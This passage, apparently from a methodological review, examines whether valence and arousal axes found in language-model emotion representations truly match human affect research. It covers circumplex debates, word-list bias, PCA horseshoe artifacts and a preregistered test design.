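Jeong's earlier study reports that none of its small models had an emotion space organised by valence, because even opposites such as happy and sad had a positive cosine similarity. The study's use of neutral texts as a baseline could explain this. Each emotion vector is a difference from neutral texts, so all the vectors include whatever separates emotional writing from neutral writing. This shared component, which PCA would remove, raises every cosine similarity. Opposites can therefore have positive cosine similarities even when there is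 a strong valence axis.

### Agreement between models trained on similar text

It is tempting to count these models as separate witnesses. Suppose that k replications estimate the same quantity, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them is then only as precise as averaging

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent replications. With ρ = 0.5, 21 replications are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of further replications would bring the total above two. Nobody has measured ρ for emotion maps, but three sources of shared error are easy to identify.

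Jeong gives three possible explanations for the agreement between model families: learning to predict text leads to this arrangement, the models inherited it from heavily overlapping training data, or it reflects how the language itself describes emotion. His results can't separate them. All three are compatible with models having a valence axis, but the axis would be evidence of something different under each. Agreement between models trained on the same web pages can't show that each model developed the axis independently. Comparing models trained on different languages or on text with little overlap would help. Apertus is useful here because its training data are public, so researchers can check what the model was trained on.

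The second is the material used to build the maps, because changing the writer can reveal a bias in the stories that adding more readers can't. Valence appears in stories by Claude, Gemma and Apertus, in comments by people, and in most of the image collections. Arousal changes with the writer and the collection.

The third is the list of emotions. Hollowell, the ETH Zurich group and *Gemotions* all used the same 171 words as the Anthropic team, and Jeong took 20 of his 21 emotions from that list. Only Sun and colleagues, with 27 emotions, and Xing and colleagues, with six, used other lists. On both of those lists, PC1 matches valence at around 0.9, but no single component matches arousal nearly as well. Both lists are short, so it is unclear whether a strong match with arousal requires many emotions or these particular 171. Testing a second long list, chosen without reference to the first,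 would distinguish between these explanations.

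## What psychologists dispute about the circumplex

The comparisons so far measure whether a model's components match valence and arousal, on the assumption that these axes describe human emotion well. But psychologists disagree about whether the two axes are basic, whether two are enough and how they relate to each other. The conclusions we can draw about a model from a match depend on which of these disagreements the human data can settle.

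### Judging words and reporting feelings

When James Russell published the circumplex, most psychologists described moods with six to twelve separate factors, such as sadness, anxiety and elation. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), he argued that these states lie on a circle, so that each is a mixture of pleasure and arousal. He tested this on 28 words, from "delighted" and "astonished" to "droopy" and "at ease". Three of his four tests were about what the words mean, and the fourth was about how people felt.

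In the first task, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. They then arranged the categories around a circle, with opposite feelings facing each other and similar ones close together. Ten students produced exactly the order Russell predicted. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 7!/2 = 2,520 ways to arrange eight items around a circle, so guessing can't explain ten matches. But the instructions asked for a circle, so the task shows that people largely agree on the order without testing whether a circle is the right shape.

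In the second test, which didn't assume a circle, another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words by similarity into 4, 7, 10 and then 13 groups. Russell used multidimensional scaling, which places words on a map so that those often grouped together are close. The misfit fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, but only to 0.053 with three, so the third dimension added very little. For the third test, he plotted the words by their average ratings for pleasure and arousal. Any two of the three maps shared 94–95% of their variance.

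For the fourth test, 343 students rated how well each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt that day. Russell ran a principal component analysis on 26 of his 28 words and two close substitutes. The first two components explained 45.8% of the variance, compared with about 11% for unrelated answers from the same number of people. The words again formed a rough circle on these two components, but more than half of the variance lay outside them. Some of that remaining variance is measurement error, since one answer about one adjective isn't very reliable.

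Pleasure and arousal were also more strongly correlated in the students' reports of their own feelings (0.36) than across the 28 words (0.03). Russell's explanation is that sorting words measures how much their meanings overlap, while self-reports also reflect which feelings tend to occur together.

The emotion maps of language models resemble the tests of meaning because they place each emotion word according to what writers associate with it. The human ratings are also judgments of words. Russell took part of the data for his third test from the 1977 work that supplied the norms used for Claude and Gemma. A correlation of 0.81 between PC1 and those norms therefore means that Claude orders emotion words much as people do when they judge words, but it doesn't measure similarity to anyone's feelings.

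Russell would say that the difference is small, because he thought people use the same mental map to interpret their own states. *Feelings or Words?* (Barrett, 2004) reports three studies of why some people emphasise valence when describing their feelings and others emphasise arousal. Barrett found some evidence that this emphasis is related to how people understand emotion words, but her results also fit the view that the reports reflect properties of the feelings themselves. Even if Russell is right about people, his argument depends on their having feelings to interpret, so a matching map in a language model isn't enough to extend the argument to the model.

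### The same circle with different axes

If Russell's circle is a compass, pleasure is east and arousal is north. In 1985, David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed the same circle but put the main axes on the diagonals. Their "positive affect" runs from south-west to north-east, and their "negative affect" from south-east to north-west. The last column lists some of the words from their diagram, taken from the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models*.

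| Compass point | Russell's category | Position on the diagonal axes | Words in the 1985 diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | pleasure | fairly high positive, fairly low negative | |
| North-east | excitement | highest positive affect | active, elated, enthusiastic |
| North | arousal | fairly high on both | |
| North-west | distress | highest negative affect | distressed, fearful |
| West | misery | fairly low positive, fairly high negative | |
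| South-west | depression | lowest positive affect | drowsy, dull |
| South | sleepiness | fairly low on both | |
| South-east | contentment | lowest negative affect | calm, at rest |

With V for valence and A for arousal, the new coordinates are

$$P = \frac{V + A}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad N = \frac{A - V}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Rotating the axes from valence and arousal (V and A) to positive and negative affect (P and N) leaves every word where it was, and since P² + N² = V² + A², the plane explains as much variance as before. Russell himself called the rotation of a circumplex arbitrary.

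Principal component analysis picks one pair of axes by variance. If words filled the circle evenly, the choice would depend on chance differences in the sample. If the words differ more in pleasantness than in arousal, PC1 falls on valence, and PC2, which must be perpendicular to PC1, falls on arousal. This happens in Gemma, where the two components explain 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance. Valence therefore varies more than arousal across these 171 words, but Gemma could still build its emotions either from valence and arousal or from positive and negative affect.

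The lack of correlation between scores on PC1 and PC2 doesn't help either, because the method guarantees it. If Gemma's components were exactly valence and arousal, scores on the diagonal axes would have a correlation of (13.4 − 26.7)/(13.4 + 26.7) = −0.33, but only because the two variances differ. A list with more variation in arousal would bring the correlation closer to zero.

Watson and Tellegen reanalysed many studies of mood using varimax rotation, which turns the axes until each item lies close to one of them where possible. They consistently found positive and negative affect. Researchers who left the components unrotated usually reported pleasantness and arousal, so two groups could find the same plane but name different "basic" dimensions.

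Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett replied in 1999 that the labels had caused much of the confusion. Watson and Tellegen's positive affect combines high activation with pleasantness, and their negative affect combines it with unpleasantness. The two are 90 degrees apart on the circle, so their independence follows from the definitions and doesn't show that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are independent. When researchers measured true opposites, such as happy and sad, and allowed for measurement error, the correlations were between −0.84 and −0.93. Russell and Barrett preferred separate axes for pleasantness and activation because Watson and Tellegen's diagonal axes each mix the two, which can vary separately.

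The labels still mislead people. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams, 2024) describes pervasive ambiguity in how researchers interpret the two terms. In Russell's first test, "happy" was at 8 degrees on the circle, close to the pleasant end of the valence axis and 37 degrees from the positive-affect axis.

By the end of the 1990s, the two sides nearly agreed on the geometry. In *Structure of self-reported current affect*, Yik, Russell and Barrett (1999) compared four sets of axes in samples of 198 and 217 people and found that they overlapped greatly but not completely. *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999), which defends Watson and Tellegen's model, acknowledges that the circumplex doesn't fit the data closely and that its dimensions aren't entirely independent. It also concludes that only pleasantness–unpleasantness is completely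 bipolar, with two ends that are true opposites. Rafaeli and Revelle describe a consensus on a two-dimensional space in which researchers may choose the axes.

Finding a matching plane in a language model is therefore evidence about the plane, but preferring one pair of axes within it requires evidence from outside the map. The maze experiment by Han and colleagues provides a little such evidence for valence. Its reward and penalty vectors are nearly opposite, which favours a single axis from bad to good over two independent systems.

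### The words on the list

Randy Larsen and Ed Diener raised a more basic problem in 1992. The words that researchers choose largely decide which dimensions appear and how evenly the circle fills. A list with many words for calm and tired states has a well-populated lower half, and a list without them gives an arc. About a third of Russell's 28 words name calm or tired states, compared with roughly a tenth of the 171 words in the Anthropic list. He picked them to represent the whole domain, so the even spread around his circle is partly a result of his selection. (Whether points form a circle at all is a separate statistical question, which the next section covers.)

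Including near-synonyms in a set of emotion words can distort the results more than leaving emotions out. Suppose a model places five emotions along pleasantness, arousal and a third dimension, helplessness, which separates fear from anger.

| Emotion | Position | PC2 score, original list | PC2 score, with five more words for fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| excited | (6, 2, 0) | 2 | 2.2 |
| calm | (6, −2, 0) | −2 | −0.9 |
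| angry | (−4, 2, −3) | 2 | −2.4 |
| afraid | (−4, 2, 3) | 2 | 1.1 |
| sad | (−4, −4, 0) | −4 | −5.3 |

In the original list, the three dimensions are uncorrelated and have sums of squares of 120, 32 and 18. PC1 is therefore pleasantness, PC2 is arousal and PC3 is helplessness. Now add "scared", "frightened", "terrified", "fearful" and "panicky", all at the same position as "afraid", x = (−4, 2, 3). Adding k copies of x to n words that average zero changes the matrix of sums of squares and products from S to

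$$S' = S + \frac{nk}{n+k}\,xx^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}160 & -20 & -30\\ -20 & 42 & 15\\ -30 & 15 & 40.5\end{pmatrix}$$

for n = k = 5. The new PC2 has weights of 0.28 on pleasantness, 0.77 on arousal and 0.57 on helplessness, which puts it 40 degrees from the arousal axis. "Angry" used to tie with "excited" and "afraid" for the highest score, and now falls below "calm". PC1 moves less, by 17 degrees.

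The correlation between PC2 and arousal over the five distinct emotions drops from 1 to 0.74, even though the model represents every emotion exactly as before. The variance shares stay at about 71%, 19% and 11%, so they don't reveal the drop. The correlations reported for arousal in Claude and Gemma are 0.66 and 0.67, and an uneven list of emotions could account for much of why they fall below 1. Adding synonyms of "calm" and "sleepy" would instead give arousal more variance and make it easier to find.

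The 171 words include at least sixteen related to fear. Researchers could check how much this affects the results by keeping one word from each group of synonyms, or by weighting the words so that each group counts once. They could also ask people to sort the same 171 words by similarity and run the same analysis on their answers. If the human PC2 didn't match arousal either, the same mismatch in a model would be consistent with the human result.

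*Dimensional space of human emotions* describes an attempt to reduce this problem in research on people. The researchers selected the most varied items from large collections, 150 narratives and 998 videos, and also used over 10,000 real-life experiences. They tried to make their rating scales diverse without making them redundant. Their rule for selecting items didn't refer to valence or arousal, although no selection is neutral.

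### Four dimensions or 27 categories

Researchers also choose what to measure about each emotion, and measuring more aspects tends to produce more dimensions. In *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, Fontaine, Scherer and colleagues (2007) described emotion words in three languages by 144 features. These covered how a person evaluates an event, bodily changes, facial and vocal expression, urges to act, feelings and attempts to control the emotion. In the questionnaire, which the University of Geneva describes in *The Grid Project*, participants judge how far they could infer each feature when someone from their culture uses one of 24 emotion terms.

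Four dimensions emerged. In order of importance, they were pleasantness, potency (or dominance), arousal and unpredictability. Arousal came third.

Later work repeated the result with other words and with real episodes. In *Mapping Emotion Terms into Affective Space*, 156 participants each rated 10 of 80 French terms on 68 features, and the same four dimensions appeared. The fourth, which the researchers call novelty, had mostly separated surprise from other emotions in the earlier studies. Its importance must therefore depend on how many words for surprise a list contains, so Larsen and Diener's objection applies here too. Fontaine, Veirman and Groenvynck, in *From meaning to experience*, asked adults to describe their most intense emotional episode of the day, name it with three terms and rate it on 137 features. The average ratings for the 95 most common terms had a very similar structure.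 This makes it less likely that the extra dimensions exist only in people's ideas about words, although the analysis still grouped experiences by word.

Gehm and Scherer report that earlier studies of emotion terms generally found two to four dimensions. Valence and activity were easy to identify, and the third dimension often resembled potency. Russell knew of such results in 1980 and argued that dimensions like dominance describe the causes or consequences of an emotion, not the emotion itself. On his account, someone frightened by a stronger opponent and someone angry at an opponent they expect to beat can feel the same displeasure and arousal.

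This may be a good defence of two dimensions for human feeling, but it doesn't support the claim that two dimensions suffice for a language model, because emotion vectors are averages over whole texts, which include the causes and consequences of feelings. The actions, thoughts and bodily feelings in the Anthropic stories also resemble the content of the Geneva questionnaire. If this comparison holds, a human-like map would have potency as its second component and arousal as its third. That would make it less surprising that arousal moves between PC2 and PC3 in Claude and Gemma, and might explain why "stubborn" and "vindictive" lie at one end of the second component in *Gemotions*.

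Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner reached a much higher count in 2017, concluding that people's reported reactions to short videos distinguished 27 kinds of emotion. They showed 2,185 videos to 853 people. Some participants named their emotional reactions in their own words, others chose from 34 categories, and others rated the videos on 14 scales such as valence, arousal and dominance. Cowen and Keltner found gradual transitions between many of the 27 kinds, for example from anxiety to fear to horror. They also found that categories such as amusement captured the reports better than the scales did.

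Russell asked how few dimensions could summarise most of the variation, while Cowen and Keltner asked how many distinctions people make reliably. With thousands of videos, a distinction can be reliable even if it explains little of the variance. By Cowen and Keltner's standard, Gemma's map certainly has more than two dimensions, because the choice of stories adds too little noise to explain the variation outside the first two components.

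The 27 categories also depend on the videos, which Cowen and Keltner searched for with their 34 categories in mind. A different collection might have supported more or fewer distinctions. Russell and Barrett's position leaves room for many categories. They distinguish affect, which is how pleasant and activated someone feels, from an emotional episode, which includes what the emotion is about, how the person interprets it and how they behave. Two people could feel equally pleasant and activated while one is amused and the other is in love. The two accounts conflict only if one is meant to describe everything about emotion.

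The same data can support both a dimensional and a categorical description. Fontaine and Scherer, in *The global meaning structure of the emotion domain*, found the four dimensions in the same order and also divided the emotion terms into categories. A model whose emotions form clusters could therefore match human structure just as well as one whose emotions form a continuous ring, and a plot of two components can't show which description fits better.

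### Whether arousal depends on valence

If valence and arousal are separate dimensions, knowing how pleasant someone feels shouldn't reveal how activated they are. But many psychologists have suggested that strong feelings of either kind are arousing, which would give a V-shaped plot with neutral feelings at the bottom. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, compared the possibilities in eight data sets. Russell and Barrett were both members of the team. The simplest V-shaped model was

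$$\text{arousal} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\lvert\text{valence}\rvert + \text{error}$$

and other versions let the two arms differ in slope or height. The team compared them with a straight line, a flexible curve and no relation at all.

| What people rated | Best-fitting shape | Variance in arousal explained |
|---|---|---|
| 956 emotional pictures, average ratings | V | 34% |
| 480 emotional pictures, individual ratings | V | 18% |
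| 16 pictures chosen to balance valence and arousal | straight line | 9% |
| 9 abstract paintings | V | 3% |
| Current feelings | V | 6% |
| Remembered emotions | V | 8% |
| Daily life, Europe | V | 1% |
| Daily life, United States | V | 1% |

(For the first row, a flexible curve with much the same shape fitted slightly better than the V.)

Seven of the eight data sets showed some kind of V, but it was weak everywhere except in ratings of pictures. The picture ratings have the same problem as the emotion words. The standard collection contains many pictures that are both arousing and strongly pleasant or unpleasant, and fewer that are pleasant and calm. This would produce a V even if valence and arousal were independent in every viewer. When the researchers used 16 pictures that covered the combinations evenly, the V disappeared and a slightly rising line fitted best.

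Individuals also differed greatly in the data sets with repeated ratings, where arousal rose with pleasantness for some and fell for others. In a separate comparison of countries, the V was steepest in Canada and Spain, shallower in Japan and Korea, and almost flat in Hong Kong. Kuppens and colleagues doubt that valence and arousal have a single fixed relation.

Valence and arousal can have a near-zero correlation and still form a V, because the downward slope on one side cancels the upward slope on the other. Likewise, a language model's PC1 and PC2 scores are always uncorrelated, but PC2 could still be high at both ends of PC1 and low in the middle. Such a shape could come from a word list or set of stories with few calm, pleasant emotions, just as the V in picture ratings can come from the choice of pictures.

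In Sun and colleagues' steering experiment, pushing a model in either direction along the valence axis raised arousal. People's average ratings of material such as words and pictures show the same pattern, but in daily life it accounts for about 1% of the variation in how activated people feel. The steering result therefore resembles how people rate emotional material more than how their own feelings vary. Because the relation between valence and arousal differs so much between people and countries, a model that matches average ratings may not match the emotional structure of any particular person.

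## Testing for a circle, a parabola and the number of dimensions

The circumplex model claims that emotions form a circle. A good match with ratings of valence and arousal doesn't establish this, because emotions could fill the plane evenly or lie along another curve and still match both sets of ratings. In language models, Sun and colleagues report a circle in a two-dimensional plane. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports a parabola in a space with many more dimensions.

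### What a filled disc would score

Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the 27 emotions in their valence–arousal plane. They measured circularity as the average distance of the emotions from the circle's centre, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. On a perfect circle all the distances are equal, so the ratio is infinite. They report 4.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B, but no comparison value for emotions that don't form a circle.

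Two such values are easy to derive if the centre is known. In an evenly filled disc of radius 1, the share of points within a distance r of the centre is r². The average distance is then 2/3 and the average squared distance is 1/2, so

$$C_{\text{disc}} = \frac{2/3}{\sqrt{1/2 - 4/9}} = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$$

For a cloud of points with a normal distribution in both directions, which is densest in the middle, the same calculation gives

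$$C_{\text{cloud}} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{4-\pi}} \approx 1.91$$

The value for Qwen3-14B is therefore what a filled disc would give. With 27 points, the ratio for a filled disc typically varies by about 0.45 from sample to sample, so a filled disc could easily give 3.13 too. Llama's 4.08 is higher, but it corresponds to a disc with a fairly small hole, whose radius is about 36% of the disc's. A filled disc would reach 4.08 in roughly 2% of samples.

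These benchmarks are still too low, because the team placed the centre where it makes the distances as equal as possible, which raises the value for a filled disc by about 4% with 27 points. The three reported values also come from different layers (5, 6 and 24), which suggests that the team picked the most circular layer in each model. If fitting the centre raises the chance of reaching 4.08 to 3%, picking the best of five independent layers would raise that chance to 14%.

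The ratio also doesn't account for gaps in the circle. Fitting a circle to Llama's ratings of the 27 emotion words, which the team used to find its axes, gives a circularity of about 5.7, higher than for any of the maps. Yet a third of that circle is empty. The gap runs 121 degrees from sadness, at the lower left, to relief, at the right, and covers the area where Russell's circle has sleepiness and contentment.

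These ratings probably explain part of the map's circularity. Sun and colleagues point out that their method doesn't strictly guarantee a circle, because the ratings describe words and the vectors come from texts. But the regression fitted the axes to bring these same vectors close to the ratings, so the map has much of the ratings' shape, apart from a stretch along each axis. The permutation test described earlier for the fitted correlations would also give a fair comparison for circularity if it shuffled the valence and arousal ratings as pairs and refitted the circle each time.

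### Tests of circular order

Psychologists usually test the order of emotions around the circle rather than their distance from its centre. Louis Guttman, who introduced the term "circumplex" in 1954, described the correlations to expect. They are highest between neighbours on the circle, fall towards the opposite side, and then rise again. For eight equally spaced feelings on a perfect circle in a plane, the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between them, so it falls from 0.71 for neighbours to 0, then −0.71, and then −1 for opposites.

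In 1987, Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie described a randomization test for predictions of this kind. Eight feelings form 28 pairs: eight are neighbours, eight are two steps apart, eight are three steps apart and four are opposites. The circumplex predicts that each pair is more similar than any pair further apart on the circle, which makes 288 predictions. The researcher subtracts the number of wrong predictions from the number of correct ones, then shuffles the labels and counts again.

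The number of feelings limits how significant the result can be. Eight feelings can go around a circle in 2,520 distinct orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/2,520. The six emotions of Xing and colleagues have 60 possible orders, so the minimum p-value is 0.017. Five emotions have only 12, so even a perfect result would give p = 0.083.

Passing the test doesn't prove the circle closes. If the eight feelings lay on a straight line in the predicted order, they would still satisfy 232 of the 288 predictions and probably pass easily. The most important comparison is between the two ends of the line. Calm and gloomy states are fairly close on Russell's circle, but they would be among the least similar on an arc that ran from gloom through fear and excitement to calm. A list with few calm emotions, like that of Sun and colleagues, can't be used to make this comparison.

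Michael Browne's model, published in 1992, tests the pattern more precisely. It gives each feeling an angle and estimates how much of its variation the circle explains. The correlation between two feelings, after allowing for the part that the circle doesn't explain, depends only on the angle θ between them:

$$\rho(\theta) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\cos\theta + \beta_2\cos 2\theta + \dots$$

The weights β can't be negative and must add up to 1. A circle in a plane needs only the β₁ term. If the later terms are large, the feelings keep their circular order but spread into more dimensions, so evidence for a ring doesn't by itself show that two dimensions are enough. Researchers can also compare a version with equally spaced angles to one that leaves the angles free.

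Variance shares provide a rougher check. When points are evenly spaced around a circle, the similarity between two points depends only on the number of steps between them. Novembre and Stephens, in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, explain that the principal components are then waves running around the circle. The two longest waves are PC1 and PC2, and they should carry equal variance. In both Gemma 2 27B and Claude, PC1 carries far more variance than PC2, so the emotions don't form an evenly filled circle. They could still lie on a circle if they were crowded at its pleasant and unpleasant ends.

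### How one dimension becomes an arc

Principal component analysis can produce a curve from data with only one underlying dimension. Suppose five feelings differ only in pleasantness, and four features of the text, such as smiling or good news, start to appear at different points between miserable and delighted.

| Feeling | Features | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| miserable | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.97 | 0.44 |
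| sad | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| neutral | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.54 |
| content | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| delighted | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.44 |

PC1 accounts for 65% of the variance and PC2 for 18%. PC2 is high for both extremes and low for neutral, so most people would call it arousal or intensity, even though only pleasantness varies. The five points lie exactly on a parabola.

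The line bends because each step changes a different feature. The four steps are perpendicular to each other, so the distance from miserable to delighted is √4 = 2. If each step had raised the same feature by 1, the distance would be 4, the points would lie on a straight line, and PC2 would explain no variance.

In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied this effect in 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. In their model, each vote divides the members at a point on a left-to-right line, much as each feature divides the feelings in the table. Multidimensional scaling, the method behind Russell's map of words, produced two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

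They then proved that an ordering along a line produces a horseshoe when the measured distance levels off for points that are far apart, as in 1 − e^(−d), where d is the true distance. With positions x running from 0 to 1, the first two components are approximately

$$\sin\!\big(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

before scaling. Diaconis and colleagues note that the second isn't exactly a quadratic function of the first, so a horseshoe needn't be a perfect parabola.

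The same curves appear in genetics, because populations that live close together tend to be genetically similar. Novembre and Stephens analysed greenish warblers, birds that live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau but don't interbreed where the two ends of the ring meet. The first two principal components of the birds' genetic data form a horseshoe, not a ring. The first component follows the birds' position along the habitat, and the second follows their distance from its middle.

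Testing the components for significance doesn't remove the problem. When Novembre and Stephens simulated 50 individuals from populations arranged along a line, 12 of the 49 possible components were significant. Those 12 components reflected real structure in the data, even though the habitat had only one dimension.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses similar results by Shinn from the same year. Shinn showed that PCA finds waves in smooth signals, such as brain recordings that change gradually over time, even when the signals don't oscillate. Very different data sets can therefore yield similar components, so a familiar shape in the components is weak evidence about what produced it.

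### Classifier accuracy as distance

Choi and Weber measured distances between emotions by how easily a classifier could tell them apart. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B comments from GoEmotions, which Sun and colleagues also used, and asked the models to choose the right emotion from a shuffled list. Gemma was right about 19% of the time and Mistral about 14%. They kept the comments each model labeled correctly and averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens. Dropping emotions with fewer than 100 correct answers left 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, including neutral.

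For every pair of emotions and every layer, they trained a classifier on 80% of the activations, using equal numbers from both emotions. They used its accuracy on the other 20% as the distance between the two emotions. Multidimensional scaling then turned each layer's distances into a map.

They compared the maps with human ratings from ANEW, a set of affect norms published in 1999 that covers 17 of the 28 GoEmotions categories. They rotated and rescaled each two-dimensional map to fit the ratings as closely as possible and measured how much of the variation in the ratings it explained. To test for significance, they shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and refitted the map each time. The match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, including the last 14. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, it was significant in 34 of 80 layers.

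Chance would produce about two significant layers in Gemma, so the match is real, although neighbouring layers are too similar to count as separate confirmations. It is much less clear that the match involves arousal. The test scores both axes together, and valence probably accounts for most of the variation in the ratings. It accounts for 78% in Llama's ratings of the 27 emotion words. A map that matched only valence could therefore pass. Choi and Weber also calculated separate correlations for valence and arousal, but their layer counts are for the combined test.

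The result also held when distance was measured by the cosine between average activations instead of by classifier accuracy, with significant matches across all layers.

### Is the parabola human-like?

In the maps of all three models, neutral sits near the bottom of a V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Choi and Weber interpret this as the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal in human ratings.

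They support this reading with Isomap, a method that measures distance along paths through neighbouring points, so it can straighten a curve. They compared how well Isomap and ordinary scaling preserve each emotion's nearest neighbours, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With one dimension, Isomap scored higher by a median of 0.16 in Gemma and 0.13 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the difference was generally below 0.03.

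The improvement with one dimension suggests that the emotions lie roughly along a bent line, but a one-dimensional scale of pleasantness would look the same if the method had bent it. Classifier accuracy makes this likely because it levels off as emotions get further apart, like the distances that Diaconis and colleagues studied. If two emotions form bell-shaped clouds whose centres are two standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is 84%. At four standard deviations it is 98%, and at six it is 99.9%. So if the classifier separates joy from both anger and neutral almost perfectly, its accuracy will barely reflect that joy is further from anger than from neutral.

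Choi and Weber found another parabola in brain recordings from 123 people who watched 28 emotional video clips, again using classifier accuracy as the distance. They present it as a parallel between models and people, but if the method bends a scale of pleasantness into an arc for language models, it would do so for brain recordings too.

The human V can't be an artifact of this kind, because the participants rated arousal directly. To test whether a model's V also reflects arousal, researchers could compare emotions that are equally pleasant but differ in arousal. On a pure arc, pleasantness alone determines the position on the second axis, so anger and sadness should score about the same. If the axis represents arousal, anger should score higher. More generally, the axis should still correlate with rated arousal after researchers remove everything that valence and its square can predict.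 *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes a related correction from genetics, which combines PCA with a model of how similarity depends on location to remove the waves that distance alone creates.

Choi and Weber tested a practical consequence of the parabola by steering Llama 3 70B. If the model's emotions lie on a curve, a straight push from joy to anger might cross a region the model doesn't normally enter and produce incoherent text. They therefore compared direct pushes with pushes that combined a step to neutral and a step from neutral to the target. Three people who didn't know which method had produced each sentence rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10.

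| Target and route | Pleasantness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

The directions clearly affect the tone of the text, but the experiment didn't show that going through neutral makes the angry sentences more coherent. The share of recognisable English words rose from 46% to 53%, which Choi and Weber call inconclusive. The experiment may not have tested the curve at all. If both steps were added to the same activation, they would combine into one straight step that doesn't pass through neutral.

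### Seventeen dimensions for twenty emotions

The same distances suggest that two dimensions are far too few. Choi and Weber report an effective dimension of about 17, out of a maximum of 19, for Gemma's 20 emotions, and 9 to 14 for Mistral's 16. They describe the structure as diffuse and don't claim that emotions occupy a plane.

However, accuracies near their ceiling make a high effective dimension almost unavoidable. Gemma's accuracy, averaged over all pairs of emotions, is above 0.9 in every layer. If every pair had exactly the same accuracy, the 20 emotions would be equally far apart, like the corners of a regular simplex, and the effective dimension would be 19. With some variation, it must still satisfy

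$$D \ge \frac{n-1}{1+n c^2}$$

where c is the standard deviation of the squared distances divided by their average. If accuracies average 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.035, c is about 0.075 and D is at least 17, however the model arranges its emotions.

Even a perfect circle in a plane could give an effective dimension close to 17. Suppose 20 emotions are evenly spaced around the circle, and the classifier separates neighbours with 80% accuracy and all other pairs with 95%. The effective dimension calculated from these accuracies is just over 16. So the 17 is poor evidence against a two-dimensional arrangement.

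The ceiling may not fully explain the high effective dimension. Choi and Weber also rescaled the accuracies so that chance accuracy counts as a distance of zero, and report that the effective dimension remained high. In the circle example, this rescaling would lower it to between 11 and 12. If Gemma's stayed near 17, its accuracies must be more uniform than those in the example, either because they are closer to the ceiling or because the emotions differ in many directions.

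They also tested whether any component stands out from the rest. For each layer, they divided the variance along each component by the variance along the next one, and compared the ratios with those from shuffled distances. In Gemma, the first component stood out from the second in 16 of 42 layers, where chance would produce about two. Beyond that, they found no consistent number of dimensions. The gap between the first and second components fits a dominant valence axis better than a circle, because an evenly filled circle would have two components with equal variance, then a drop in variance at the third.

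The emotion vectors themselves give a fairer estimate of the number of dimensions, because distances between them don't level off. Hollowell found effective dimensions of around 7 or 8 for six Gemma 2 models and 171 emotions. That is well above two but less than half of 17, even though his list of emotions is more than eight times as long.

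## Designing a confirmatory test

Most of the evidence on emotion maps comes from studies that made some of their choices after seeing the data. In a confirmatory test, the laboratory writes down its hypotheses, thresholds and analysis plan and deposits them with a date (preregistration) before it records any activations.

For his study of six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell registered the direction of each predicted effect and, for most comparisons between models, a minimum size. Some predictions failed. He expected PC1's share of the variance to rise with model size, but it fell by almost five percentage points. He also expected assistant training to strengthen the match between PC2 and arousal, but the match weakened at all three sizes, though by less than the minimum he had registered.

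His study's registration set no pass mark for the axes themselves. A later rule required only that both correlations be significant and that arousal's be the weaker, so an arousal correlation of 0.36 was enough to pass. He also settled some details of the grading after extraction, when he already had measured values. A laboratory can avoid this by running its finished analysis code on simulated data before it extracts anything.

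The layer rule caused a less obvious problem. Two-thirds of 26 layers is 17.33, which rounds to 17. In the smallest base model, the correlation between arousal and PC2 is 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. This correlation therefore rises by 0.17 from the smallest base model to the largest if the smallest is read at layer 17, but by only 0.01 at layer 18.

### Four hypotheses with thresholds

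All four hypotheses concern held-out emotions.

| Hypothesis | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Valence axis | correlation of PC1 scores with rated valence | at least 0.5 |
| Arousal axis beyond valence | correlation of arousal-axis scores with rated arousal, after removing what valence and its square predict | at least 0.3 |
| Circular order | correct predictions, out of 288, about which of two pairs of emotions is closer | at least 252 on average |
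| No further stable dimensions | share of repeatable variance along any other component | below 5% |

The thresholds are judgements, and another laboratory could defend different ones. A correlation of 0.5 means that valence ratings account for a quarter of the variation in scores. Arousal has a lower threshold because the claim being tested is weaker, namely that the model has an arousal axis at all. Removing the square of valence helps avoid mistaking an arc that valence alone could produce for an arousal axis.

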